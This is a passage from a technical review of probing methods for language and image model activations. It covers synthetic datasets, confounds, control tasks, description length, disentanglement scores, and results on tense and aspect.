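How the attributes are coded can change which of two networks looks better. Kutluozen and colleagues compared two pretrained image encoders with untrained ones on dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D. They measured how much of the activations' variation the attributes explained, using three ways of coding the attributes. In two of the six comparisons, whether the pretrained or the untrained network scored higher depended on the coding.

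There are several ways to repair the angle labels, and most have a cost:

- Keep only a quarter turn. *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) does this for dSprites, which leaves 10 angles and 184,320 images, and *DSReg* (2026) also uses a quarter-turn version. For hearts, a single number now works almost perfectly. For squares each image has one label, but the two ends of the range, 0 and 83 degrees, still look only 7 degrees apart, so the jump remains.
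- Merge the labels of images that look alike, as Scimeca and colleagues did. But squares then have no labels above 90 degrees and ellipses none above 180, so a large angle gives away that the shape is a heart.
- Leave out symmetrical objects. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), a test of how well models judge rotation, excludes objects such as a round vase and keeps 73 with a recognisable front, such as a sofa.
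- Choose the movement to suit the objects. All the shapes in MPI3D are symmetrical about some axis, but the robot arm never turns them about that axis, so its joint angles stay visible.

3D Shapes avoids the jump because its angles only run from −30 to 30 degrees. *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* (2024) calls this attribute azimuth, the horizontal viewing angle. The room turns with the object, so the angle is visible even when the object is a sphere. A probe may therefore recover the angle from the corners of the room.

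Plotting predicted angles against true ones can reveal a shape's symmetries when nobody has listed them in advance. *Unsupervised Object Representation Learning using Translation and Rotation Group Equivariant VAE* (2022) did this for dSprites with a model that had learned rotation without labels, and the plot clearly showed each shape's symmetry.

### Cues that come with the rendering

Even when a dataset crosses all its attributes, a probe may be able to read a label from something simpler than the attribute. Area is an example. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) redraws dSprites with a square 20 pixels wide, before any rescaling, and an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. If the ellipse is also 20 pixels long, and the size setting multiplies both lengths, the two shapes cover these numbers of pixels:

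| Size setting | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 100 | 144 | 196 | 256 | 324 | 400 |
| Ellipse | 39 | 57 | 77 | 101 | 127 | 157 |

A classifier that labels an image "square" when it has more than 135 white pixels is right for 10 of the 12 combinations of shape and size, or 83%, without any information about outlines. The pixel count therefore still helps predict shape, even though the design crosses shape with size. Giving both shapes the same area would make length the cue instead, because the largest ellipse would be about 32 pixels long compared with the square's 20. It is more practical to report the pixel count's score next to the probe's, much as Ettinger and colleagues used averaged word vectors to check their sentences.

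Position is even easier to recover. For a given shape and size, the sum of the white pixels' horizontal coordinates increases linearly as the shape moves right, so a linear probe could recover position from the raw pixels without a network. In 3D Shapes, the floor is always at the bottom of the image, so a few pixels there are enough to identify its colour. Kutluozen and colleagues found that a linear probe recovered the attributes of 3D Shapes about equally well from a pretrained encoder and an untrained one.

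The drawing method also leaves traces in the image. On a coarse grid, tilted edges look jagged while upright ones stay smooth, so jaggedness can reveal a shape's angle. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* reduces this effect by drawing each shape on a grid of 256 by 256 pixels, rotating and scaling it, and only then shrinking the image.

In three-dimensional scenes, objects also cast shadows. If the lamp never moves, an object's shadow always falls on the same side, and a probe could get the object's shape or size from the shadow. Johnson and colleagues shifted the lights and camera by small random amounts in every CLEVR image, which makes the shadows less predictable but doesn't remove them. Gondal and colleagues lit the MPI3D box fairly evenly from three sources.

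In dSprites, the object is trivial to find because the background is plain and every white pixel belongs to the shape. Gondal and colleagues describe three variants that make this harder. Color-dSprites gives the shapes random colours, and Noisy-dSprites puts them on a noisy background. Scream-dSprites uses a random patch of Edvard Munch's *The Scream* as the background and inverts the patch's colours inside the shape, so the shape has no fixed colour. Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, which draws the same layouts in two visual styles.

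### Images made by image generators

A renderer can draw only what somebody has modelled. A 3D artist would need some time to model a horse covered in sheep's wool with tiger stripes, but an image generator can produce an image of one from an instruction and a few example images. The image may not match the request, though, just as a sentence written by a language model may not.

In *What Makes a Gavagai?*, Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026) used a generator to build the Synthetic Gavagai dataset, published in November 2026. The name comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who imagined hearing the unknown word "gavagai" as a rabbit ran past and noted that it could mean the rabbit, a part of it or something else about the scene. The dataset tests whether models that take both images and text can solve a similar puzzle. The model is given images of one animal from an invented category and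 a few from outside it, and must determine whether shape, texture or pattern defines the category.

There are 8 body shapes, from cat to camel, 5 textures, such as snake scales and feathers, and 5 patterns, such as leopard spots and plain. Ogata and colleagues produced the images in three stages with Gemini 3.1 Flash Image:

1. They generated each animal with its natural coat in 8 combinations of background, pose and camera view, which gave 64 base images. They assigned the backgrounds so that none of them predicted a shape or a pose.
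2. They generated close-ups of each texture in 4 colours and added each pattern, which gave 100 reference images. Because of the colours, wool is not always white, and hue alone does not identify a texture.
3. They had the generator replace the animal's coat in a base image with the surface from a randomly cropped piece of a reference image. The instructions never named the texture or pattern, because a word like "elephant" might have added large ears as well as wrinkled skin.

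Ogata and colleagues made one image for every combination of shape, setting, texture and pattern, giving 8 × 8 × 5 × 5 = 1,600 images. Four people then checked whether each image kept its original shape, pose and background, whether the surface matched the reference, and whether the new coat looked natural over the whole body. The researchers kept an image only if all four people accepted it. Some images had lost their pattern, some still showed patches of the original coat, and others had distorted bodies. The researchers regenerated and rechecked some of the rejected images, and 1,103 of the 1,600 (69%) eventually passed. Without the check, up to three in ten labels could have been attached to a faulty image.

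The check reduced the number of images for each of the 200 combinations of shape, texture and pattern from 8 to an average of 5.5. As with filtered sentences, the design may no longer be balanced, for instance if images of feathered pigs failed the check more often than images of feathered cats. To protect their test, Ogata and colleagues chose the images for each puzzle to fit a fixed scheme. Of the eight images the model must classify, two share only their shape with the example, two only their texture, two only their pattern, and two share none of these. The same eight images appear in three versions of the puzzle with different correct answers, so a flaw that makes one image stand out can't reveal the correct answer in all three.

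The people checking the images also knew which attributes each one was supposed to have, and it is easier to agree that faint marks are leopard spots than to name them unprompted. When Ogata and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-32B, one of the larger models they tested, to pick each attribute from a list, it identified the shape in 99% of cases, the texture in 91% and the pattern in 79%. The lower score for patterns could be because the model recognises them less well or because the images are unclear. Having people label the images without knowing the intended attributes would help to separate these explanations.

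## How is it measured whether activations carry a label?

A probe's accuracy in predicting the label depends on the kind of probe, where in the network it takes its input, and which items the researcher holds out for testing.

### Two ways to find a direction

The usual probe for an attribute with two values is logistic regression. Write h for the list of activations, w for a list of weights of the same length, and b for one extra number. The probe computes

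p(past) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)),

where w · h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. If w · h + b is 0, the probability is 0.5. If it is 2, the probability is 0.88, and if it is −2, 0.12. The fitting procedure looks for the w and b that give the correct labels of the training items the highest probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. The list w is then the direction for tense.

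For attributes with more than two values, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses one list of weights per value and the softmax function, which turns the resulting sums into probabilities that add up to 1. Mueller and colleagues instead trained a separate yes/no probe for each value, such as one for positive sentiment, and randomly dropped examples of the more common answer until yes and no were equally frequent. They also checked that each probe scored at chance on the attributes it was not meant to detect, because a tense probe that also predicts sentiment, for example, has picked up more than tense.

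The other common method needs no fitting. The researcher averages the activations of all past-tense sentences, does the same for the present tense, and subtracts:

d = mean(past) − mean(present).

In the toy example with two numbers per sentence, the past-tense sentences (4, 1) and (3, 1) average (3.5, 1), and the present-tense sentences (1, 3) and (0, 2) average (0.5, 2.5). The difference between these averages, d, is (3, −1.5). A sentence counts as past tense if d · h is above 3.375, the value at the midpoint between the two averages. d · h is 10.5 and 7.5 for the past-tense sentences, and −1.5 and −3 for the present-tense ones.

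The two methods can disagree. Suppose the first activation equals the tense, coded as +1 or −1, plus a disturbance from the sentence's topic, and the second equals the disturbance alone. The averages for the two tenses differ only in the first activation, so the difference of means ignores the second. If the disturbance has a standard deviation of 3, this direction classifies just 63% of sentences correctly. Logistic regression can subtract the second activation from the first and classify every sentence correctly. But in a real network it has to estimate hundreds of weights, and with few sentences some of them will fit chance patterns in the sample.

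A difference of means also depends heavily on the crossed design. If 80% of the past-tense sentences and 20% of the present-tense sentences are questions, d contains the tense difference plus 0.6 times the difference between questions and statements, assuming the two differences add in the activations. In a crossed dataset, the difference between questions and statements cancels.

### Which layer and which token

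Researchers often train one probe per layer and plot the scores. Reporting only the best layer's score inflates the result if the layer was chosen using the same test sentences. With 160 test sentences, a guessing probe's score has a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the best of 12 such probes would average 56% instead of 50% if they guessed independently. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar, but choosing the layer with a third set of sentences avoids it. Mueller and colleagues trained their probes on the middle layer of each model when they tested how well probes recover each attribute.

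A model like GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the activations at a token can only contain information from that token and the ones before it. The activations at "dog" are identical in "The dog barked" and "The dog barks", so a tense probe trained there on statements has to score 50%, and a higher score points to a mistake in the experiment. At "barked", the probe can use the verb's ending. At the full stop, it can succeed only if the model has carried the information forward from the verb.

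The tense of a sentence can become clear at different positions, and in a question that starts with "Did", the first word reveals it. Reading activations at the main verb or the last token is therefore more useful than reading them at the third token. Averaging over all tokens avoids the choice, but then a single word such as "Did" may be enough to determine the label. Many image encoders pose the same problem because they divide the picture into patches and compute activations for each one.

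### Which items to keep back

Splitting the data randomly by sentence tests the probe on new sentences made of words it saw in training, so it could succeed by memorising those words. Holding out some words from training, such as five verbs, rules this out.

A split by combination keeps a pairing of values, such as plural subjects in questions, out of the training data. In the dataset of 4,000 sentences built from 20 nouns and 25 verbs, this sets aside 1,000 sentences, half of them in the past tense. The researcher trains the tense probe on plural statements and singular questions, then tests it on plural questions such as "Did the dogs bark?" and "Do the dogs bark?" If the probe fails, the direction it found for tense depends on what else is in the sentence.

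The researcher has to hold out plural questions in both tenses. If only the past-tense ones were held out, a probe that always answered "past" would score 100% on them, and the remaining questions would be mostly in the present tense. But holding out both tenses also removes the word "do" from the training data, because it occurs only in present-tense plural questions. A failure could then come from either the missing word or the missing combination of plural and question. The version with "was barking" avoids this problem because every auxiliary in the held-out questions also occurs in the statements.

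### What to compare a score with

The lowest baseline for a probe's accuracy is chance, which is the share of the most common label and is not always 50%. The next is the accuracy of a classifier that receives only surface cues, such as the words in the sentence or the number of white pixels in the image. On the 4,000 sentences, a word-based classifier reaches 75% for tense even on new verbs, so a probe that reaches 80% is 30 points above chance but only 5 points above that classifier.

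An untrained baseline shows how much of the score comes from training the network. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, made these comparisons for ELMo, a language model that assigns each word a vector that depends on its context. Its lowest layer represents each word on its own, and two further layers bring in the context. For the untrained baseline, Voita and Titov kept the lowest layer and replaced the weights above it with random ones. These are some of the accuracies:

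| What the probe predicts | Words alone | Untrained layers | Trained first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| Type of phrase | 75.9% | 77.6% | 86.4% |
| Role in the event, such as who acted | 81.1% | 84.4% | 91.9% |
| Relation between two things mentioned | 55.8% | 69.1% | 75.2% |

Random layers improve the probe's score because they mix information from neighbouring words into each word's vector, which the probe can use even though the layers are untrained. For relations, mixing added 13 points and training another 6. For phrase type, mixing added 2 points and training another 9. Without the middle column, which gives the random network's scores, a reader would credit the whole gain to training. Any report of probe scores should include this column, because a linear probe can score almost perfectly on a random network.

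### Does the probe learn the task by itself?

A probe is itself trained, so with enough labelled examples it might learn to recognise each word from its activations and memorise that word's usual label. Its score would then show that the activations identify the words, which is expected, but not that the model has computed their part of speech.

Hewitt and Liang measure this danger with a *control task*. They give every word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45, the number of tags in the real task, and label each occurrence of the word with it. If "dog" draws tag 17, it keeps tag 17 in every sentence. The tags have nothing to do with language, so a probe can predict them only by memorising the list. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first context layer, three probes that look equally good turn out to be very different:

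| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe could memorise nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that the activations carry the labels. Shrinking the probe reduced this problem, as did training it on fewer sentences or penalising large weights. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way of restraining probes, mostly did not help. The large probe also made some errors that the linear one avoided, such as often labelling "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." a plural name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate signs of a plural and a name into a category that the model had not formed.

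Linear probes are not always the better choice. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the simplest probe scored 89.0% and a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3%. The activations may therefore hold some of the information in a form that the simplest probe misses.

Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. Linear probes for part of speech scored 97.2% on ELMo's first context layer, 96.6% on the second and 96.3% on an untrained version. The second layer was only slightly more accurate than the untrained version, but it had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained version. Hewitt and Liang suggest, as an alternative hypothesis, that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on the part of speech.

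*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity is misleading. Its method, which replaces the separate classifier with a prompt to the language model, scored 74.48% on the control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective method tested, although comparisons with random models had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone, because a model's activations contain the identity of each word, and any method that uses this information can do well on the control task.

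On small synthetic datasets, even a linear probe can memorise which label goes with each verb. With 768 weights, it can usually fit any assignment of two labels to 25 verbs, so the good selectivity of linear probes in the table is partly due to the large vocabulary of newspaper text. Testing on new words solves this problem. Hewitt and Liang point out that no probe can beat chance on the control task for words that were absent from training. When every test verb is new, selectivity therefore equals accuracy minus chance, and memorising the training verbs can't explain the probe's accuracy.

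High selectivity also does not rule out confounds. A probe for sentence type that only detects the final question mark gets everything right on the real task and fails on random labels attached to verbs, so it is perfectly selective. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but that conclusion would be wrong for this probe.

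Researchers still use control tasks, both in their original form and in versions adapted to other confounds. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives each word a random part of speech, as Hewitt and Liang did. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026) uses probes on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether copying an activation into another run will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, to measure how well a probe can do from position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position.

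The study scores probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher on the real labels than on labels shuffled within positions, and position can't explain the difference. It averaged about 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model.

### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov argue that accuracy leaves out the effort needed to reach it. They imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the activations, and calculate how many bits the sender must transmit. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits: 0.014 bits for a probability of 0.99, 1 bit for 0.5 and 6.6 bits for 0.01. The receiver does not have the trained probe, so the total must also account for the probe. This total is the *description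 length*, and there are two ways to compute it.

The *online code* accounts for the probe indirectly. The sender transmits a first small block of labels without any probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat. Suppose there are 2,560 training sentences labelled past or present. Without a probe, the labels take 2,560 bits. If a probe trained on the first 20 sentences encodes the rest at 0.1 bits each, the total is 20 + 2,540 × 0.1 = 274 bits. If a probe on another layer does no better than chance until it has been trained on 640 sentences, and then encodes the rest at 0.1 bits each, the total is 640 + 1,920 × 0.1 = 832 bits, even though the two probes can end with the same accuracy.

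The length of the *variational code* is the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights plus the number needed for the labels. A weight whose exact value hardly matters takes few bits to describe. Training the probe to minimize this total removes units that save fewer bits on the labels than their weights take to describe.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment using a large probe with two hidden layers. The code lengths here are in thousands of bits and come from the online code. Sending the tags without a probe would take about 5,100 thousand bits.

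| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (words alone) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but its code for the random tags was almost twice as long. The variational code gave similar results. Its probe for layer 1 started with 1,000 units in each hidden layer. For the real tags, it kept 55 and 35 inputs to the last two sets of weights, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags.

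Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on layer 0. Accuracy was higher for the random tags with eight of them, while code length was shorter for the real tags with all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by code length. Code length also showed a wider gap between trained and untrained networks. For roles in an event, it was 212 thousand bits for the trained first layer and 365 thousand for the untrained layers, close to the 381 thousand for the words alone.

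The method became popular for comparing trained encoders with random ones. The code lengths it produces depend on the number of items and the size of the blocks, so they can be compared only within one dataset. A short code shows that the label is easy to extract, but a label can be easy to extract just because a question mark gives it away.

### Scores for many features at once

A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of features, while a synthetic dataset has several known attributes. To summarise how well the features match the attributes, researchers use scores first developed for networks that compress images or signals into a few numbers.

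The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the average absolute correlation between attributes and the features they are paired with. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) and *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) pair each attribute with a different feature and choose the pairing with the highest average. Mueller and colleagues pair each attribute with its best feature, even if two attributes share one. They choose the features on the training data and compute the correlations on test sentences in which the attributes are independent.

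The two rules can give different scores. Suppose tense and number are independent and each coded +1 or −1, and that one feature equals their sum while another is pure noise. The sum has a correlation of 0.71 with each attribute. The MCC is 0.71 under the rule of Mueller and colleagues but about 0.35 under one-to-one pairing, because one attribute must be paired with the noise.

*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) introduced the *mutual information gap* (MIG), which measures whether each attribute is captured mainly by a single feature. Mutual information is how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the attribute. For each attribute, the gap is the highest mutual information with any feature minus the second highest, divided by the attribute's entropy, which is its total uncertainty. The MIG is the average gap over all attributes and lies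 between 0 and 1. For example, if tense has two equally common values, its entropy is 1 bit. If the best feature provides 0.9 bits of information about tense and the next best provides 0.2, the gap for tense is 0.7.

Adding an exact copy of the best feature reduces the mutual information gap (MIG) to 0, although no information is lost. This is why the MIG fell from 81 to 6 out of 100 when Zhang and colleagues spread each attribute of their perfect code over two numbers. Estimating the MIG also involves choices. For example, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) sorts the values of each feature into 20 bins and uses 10,000 items.

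*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) splits the question into three parts: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). *DCI-ES* (2022) adds explicitness (E) and a score for size (S). The calculation starts by using a classifier to predict each attribute from all the features and measuring how important each feature was to the prediction.

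*Disentanglement* asks whether a feature matters for only one attribute. Divide the feature's importances by their sum so that they add up to 1, call them p₁ to p_K for K attributes, and compute

D = 1 + Σ pⱼ log_K pⱼ,

where an importance of 0 contributes nothing. With two attributes, the logarithm has base 2. A feature with importances 0.9 for tense and 0.1 for number scores 1 − 0.137 − 0.332 = 0.53. One with 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0, and one with 1 and 0 scores 1. The overall score is an average over features, weighted by their total importance.

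The logarithm's base is easy to get wrong because papers often omit it, as Mueller and colleagues do in their main formula. Natural logarithms would give 0.67 and 0.31 for the first two features, so a completely mixed feature would seem partly disentangled. Even with the right base, the score depends on the number of attributes. In a dataset with four attributes, a feature with importances 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0 scores 0.77.

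*Completeness* measures how far an attribute depends on only one feature. The formula is the same, but it is applied to the importances of all features for one attribute, with the number of features as the base. In a dictionary of 32,000 features, an attribute spread evenly over ten of them scores 0.78, so a fairly high score can occur even when an attribute is split across several features.

*Informativeness* measures how well a classifier can predict the attribute from all the features together, for instance by its accuracy. *Explicitness* measures how simple that classifier can be. The researcher trains classifiers of increasing capacity, plots their error against capacity, and measures the area between this curve and the lowest error reached. Explicitness is 1 minus the normalised area, so it is 1 if the simplest classifier does as well as any other. Description length similarly takes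 the classifier's complexity into account.

### When the scores themselves mislead

In *Who Guards the Guardians?* (February 2026), Joshi, Saulus and colleagues tested these scores on encodings whose quality they knew. They drew values for the attributes, usually 1,000 samples of five attributes, and computed the features from them by formula, without training a network. In one encoding each feature was a rescaled copy of one attribute, and in another each was a mixture of several. If a score changed while the formula stayed the same, the change was due to a flaw in the score.

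Correlated attributes caused errors in both directions. The MIG should be 1 for a perfect encoding, but it fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation between attributes rose from 0 to 0.99. For example, if tense and number agree in 90% of sentences, the number feature alone supplies 0.53 bits about tense. A perfect tense feature supplies 1 bit, so the gap is only 0.47, even though each feature still copies exactly one attribute. The MCC correctly stayed at about 1.

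The MCC was misleading for mixed encodings. Joshi and colleagues give an extreme case in which two features each equal the sum of the same two attributes. Neither feature separates the attributes, but each has a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2) with both of them, where ρ is the correlation between the attributes. That is 0.71 for independent attributes and 0.97 at ρ = 0.9. A researcher who compared MCCs on correlated data could mistake this encoding for a nearly perfect one. Disentanglement distinguished mixed from perfect encodings better, but it dropped almost to zero for even moderate mixing, so it barely distinguished mixed encodings from useless ones.

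If one attribute completely determines another, the disentanglement score can also drop even when the encoding is perfect. Joshi and colleagues made one attribute the cube of another. A flexible classifier can then predict both attributes from either feature, so the importance of each attribute is spread across both features, and collecting more samples doesn't help.

Missing attributes can go unnoticed. The MCC was 1.0 when the encoding contained only one of ten attributes, because the average included only the pairs that could be formed. Joshi and colleagues also prove that disentanglement and completeness approach 1 in this situation as the sample grows, because an attribute that no feature predicts has almost no weight in the average. However, they report that disentanglement declined in one experiment, so the effect may depend on sample size. Informativeness does drop when attributes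 are missing, which is a good reason to report it alongside the other scores.

These scores can also mislead when there are more features than attributes, as there are in every sparse autoencoder. When the encoding represented each attribute by its sine and cosine, the natural way to encode a heart's rotation, the MCC was about 0.85. It fell to about 0.65 when ten features shared each attribute, although the attributes remained fully recoverable. The disentanglement score of a mixed encoding rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 features per attribute to about 0.80 with ten, although the encoding was no less mixed.

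The number of samples also matters, because with few samples some random feature will correlate with any attribute by luck. Joshi and colleagues obtained an MCC of 0.83 from pure noise with half as many features as samples, and they consider the MCC unreliable once the ratio of features to samples exceeds 0.1. But their formula for the score of noise, √(2 ln m / n) for m features and n samples, grows very slowly with m. The values they list for it match ten features and between 10 and 100 samples. For 4,096 features and 500 samples, where the ratio is above 8, the formula gives only 0.18. Having few samples therefore inflates the score much more than having many features. Joshi and colleagues recommend also computing every score on random features, with the same numbers of features and samples, and this check doesn't depend on the formula.

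For real encodings, the MCC mostly settled by about 100 samples. Scores that rely on a trained predictor or an estimate of information, such as disentanglement and the MIG, needed about 500 or more, and the MIG could not be computed with 50. When attributes are correlated, Joshi and colleagues prefer R², the share of an attribute's variation that a regression on all the features explains. R² stayed near 0 for noise, but it is 1 even for a linear mixture from which the attributes can be recovered, so it measures whether the information is present, not whether individual features separate it.

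Joshi and colleagues studied continuous attributes, not discrete ones such as tense, so their exact figures may not apply to synthetic sentences. The threshold of 500 also assumes independent samples, but synthetic sentences that share a few verbs are not independent.

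## Which attributes have been recovered from language and image models?

Researchers can recover the tense of a sentence from language models almost without error, and colour and shape from image models nearly as well. Results are weaker when an attribute depends on how several words or objects fit together, or when a direction found in one kind of input is applied to a very different kind.

### Tense and aspect in English

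Klerings and colleagues assembled 1,543 sentences, 692 from news text and the rest from GPT-4o. They then dropped surplus sentences, leaving 348 for each of the three tenses and 261 for each of the four aspects. The rare combinations of tense and aspect came largely from GPT-4o and the common ones from newspapers, so a probe could have learned to tell the two sources apart. The test set comes from neither source, which guards against this.

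The table gives F1 scores from the best layer. F1 penalises both missed items and false alarms, and a perfect probe scores 1.

| What the probe predicts | Number of values | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Aspect | 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Tense and aspect together | 12 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Scores for tense and aspect already exceeded 0.90 at the embedding layer, the natural baseline. Later layers raised scores most for the twelve combinations of tense and aspect, probably because a phrase like "had been driving" spreads its tense and aspect over three words.

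How the token vectors were combined also affected the scores. Klerings and colleagues summed the vectors of all N tokens and divided by √N, which tends to give longer sentences longer vectors. "She will have been driving her car" has three more words than "She drives her car", so part of the aspect score may come from length. Plain averaging, which removes this cue, scored lower. Using the final token alone did slightly worse than the sum and worked well only in the earlier middle layers.

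Klerings and colleagues found a direction for each value, such as "past", by averaging the activations of sentences with that value and giving less weight to directions in which those sentences vary a lot. They took future minus past as the tense direction and progressive minus perfect as the aspect direction. The cosine between these two directions, which would be 1 if they were the same and 0 if they were at right angles, was 0.02 at layer 7 of Llama. Averaged over all such pairs of differences, at the layers where steering worked best, the cosine was 0.045 for Llama and 0.118 for Qwen.

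Klerings and colleagues conclude that the models encode tense and aspect largely independently. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so a value of 0.02 is no more than unrelated directions would produce, but Qwen's average is several times larger. The clusters in their plots also need careful interpretation. In Qwen, differences between the tenses account for 72% of the variation along the three tense directions, but these activations come from the embedding layer, before the model has processed any context.

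Klerings and colleagues got stronger evidence by steering the models, which they did at the latest token in each step of writing. They then fed the finished text back into the unsteered model and used their probes to check its tense and aspect. When the model could write any sentence, steering tense succeeded in 94% of cases in Llama and 96% in Qwen, but steering aspect succeeded in only 66% and 51%. When the model had to repeat or convert a given sentence, the success rate for aspect was as low as 18%. All these figures somewhat overstate how well steering works, because they come from the best of many combinations of layer and steering strength.

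The steering also changed more than intended. On average, fewer than half of the outputs were well formed, had the intended value and kept the other attribute unchanged. Steering therefore did not control the attributes independently, even though their directions were nearly perpendicular. The topic often changed too. When asked for any sentence, Llama wrote about a sunset over the ocean. It wrote about a 25-year-old vegetarian when steered towards the present tense, and about a new policy in schools when steered towards the future tense. A tense's direction may include subjects that often appear with that tense in ordinary text.

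The effect of steering also depended on which token was steered. In one example, Llama had to repeat "It is snowing." Steering at the token just before the verb gave "It was snowing", steering at the verb changed nothing, and steering at the final tokens produced a different sentence. Klerings and colleagues tried this on only a few examples, but the pattern is plausible because the model has to determine the tense before it writes the verb.

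### Tense in eight languages

If a model represents tense itself, a direction found in one language should also work in others. In *TenseLoC*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with English, German, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Thai. They extracted clauses with a subject, verb and object from annotated text and used programs to rewrite each clause in the past, present and future. This gave 18,580 training sentences and 4,646 test sentences. Some are odd, such as "We lacked sufficient information of an investigation", but each comes with two versions that differ from it only in tense. They used a parallel set with added words like "yesterday" to check whether their results depended on such words.

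The probes read the activations at the main verb, not at auxiliaries such as "will". In Spanish, the verb itself changes in all three tenses ("hablé", "hablo", "hablaré"), so its embedding can reveal the tense. In English, "lack" has the same embedding in "We lack" and "We will lack", so a probe can distinguish the two tenses only after the model has brought in information from "will". Success in an early layer is therefore more informative for English than for Spanish.

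Tumurchuluun and colleagues recovered tense from early layers onwards when they put only a weak penalty on the probe's weights. With a stronger penalty, which forces the probe to rely on fewer activations, they recovered it only from later layers. Tense may be spread over many activations in early layers and become easier to find in a few activations in later layers.

Transfer between languages peaked later still, at around layer 25 of 32. Probes transferred best within a language family, especially among the Romance languages, although French did worst of these. Probes trained on most languages transferred poorly to Hindi and Thai. Thai verbs don't change form for tense, so a probe that has learned to recognise verb endings can't use them in Thai.

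In another test, the researchers trained a probe on seven languages and tested it on the eighth. The past tense transferred best. Among the Romance languages, scores for the present and future fell towards chance, so the evidence for a shared representation is stronger for the past tense than for tense in general.

To find where the model uses tense, Tumurchuluun and colleagues gave it a full sentence followed by the start of the same sentence. In one prompt, the full sentence was about a cat that relaxed on a mat and ate an apple, and the repetition stopped just before "ate", which the model should supply. They added random noise to the embeddings of the words that carry the tense, which made "ate" less likely, and then restored the original activations in one part of the network at a time. Restoring the output of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, helped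 most at around layer 16, and this held across languages and tenses. However, the model could answer by copying "ate" from the full sentence, so the peak at layer 16 may partly reflect copying instead of tense. The test used only five prompts per tense and language.

They then steered the model with features from a sparse autoencoder at layers 15 and 16. The model had to choose among three verb forms in sentences such as "Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman." Multiplying the features chosen for the present tense by five raised accuracy on present-tense questions from 39% to 50%, but lowered it on past-tense questions from 81% to 72%. The features chosen for the past at layer 15 raised past-tense accuracy by 3 points and future-tense accuracy by 9. These features affect the choice of verb form but don't separate the tenses well. In German, the same English-derived features raised accuracy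 for the past and present but not for the future, which German forms with a different word order.

### Ranking many attributes at once

A probe tests for one attribute at a time and doesn't show whether that attribute matters much to the overall arrangement of the activations. *Metric Learning Encoding Models* address this by working in the opposite direction, using the labels to predict how far apart the activations of any two sentences are.

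For each pair of sentences, the method lists the differences in their attributes. An attribute such as tense counts as 0 if the two sentences share it and 1 if they don't. A graded attribute such as word frequency counts as the size of the difference. If d is this list of differences, the predicted distance is

√(dᵀ W d),

where W is a table of weights that the method learns. Suppose the weight is 4 for tense and 1 for number. Two sentences that differ only in tense are then √4 = 2 apart, two that differ only in number are 1 apart, and two that differ in both are √5, or about 2.2, apart. W also has weights for pairs of attributes. A weight of 0.5 for tense and number together would increase the last distance to √6, or about 2.4.

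The method chooses W so that the predicted distances rank the sentence pairs as closely as possible to the order of the actual distances. The rank correlation between predicted and actual distances measures the fit. To find an attribute's importance, the researcher shuffles the differences in that attribute among the test pairs and measures how much the correlation drops. If the correlation falls from 0.60 to 0.45 when tense is shuffled, the importance of tense is 0.15.

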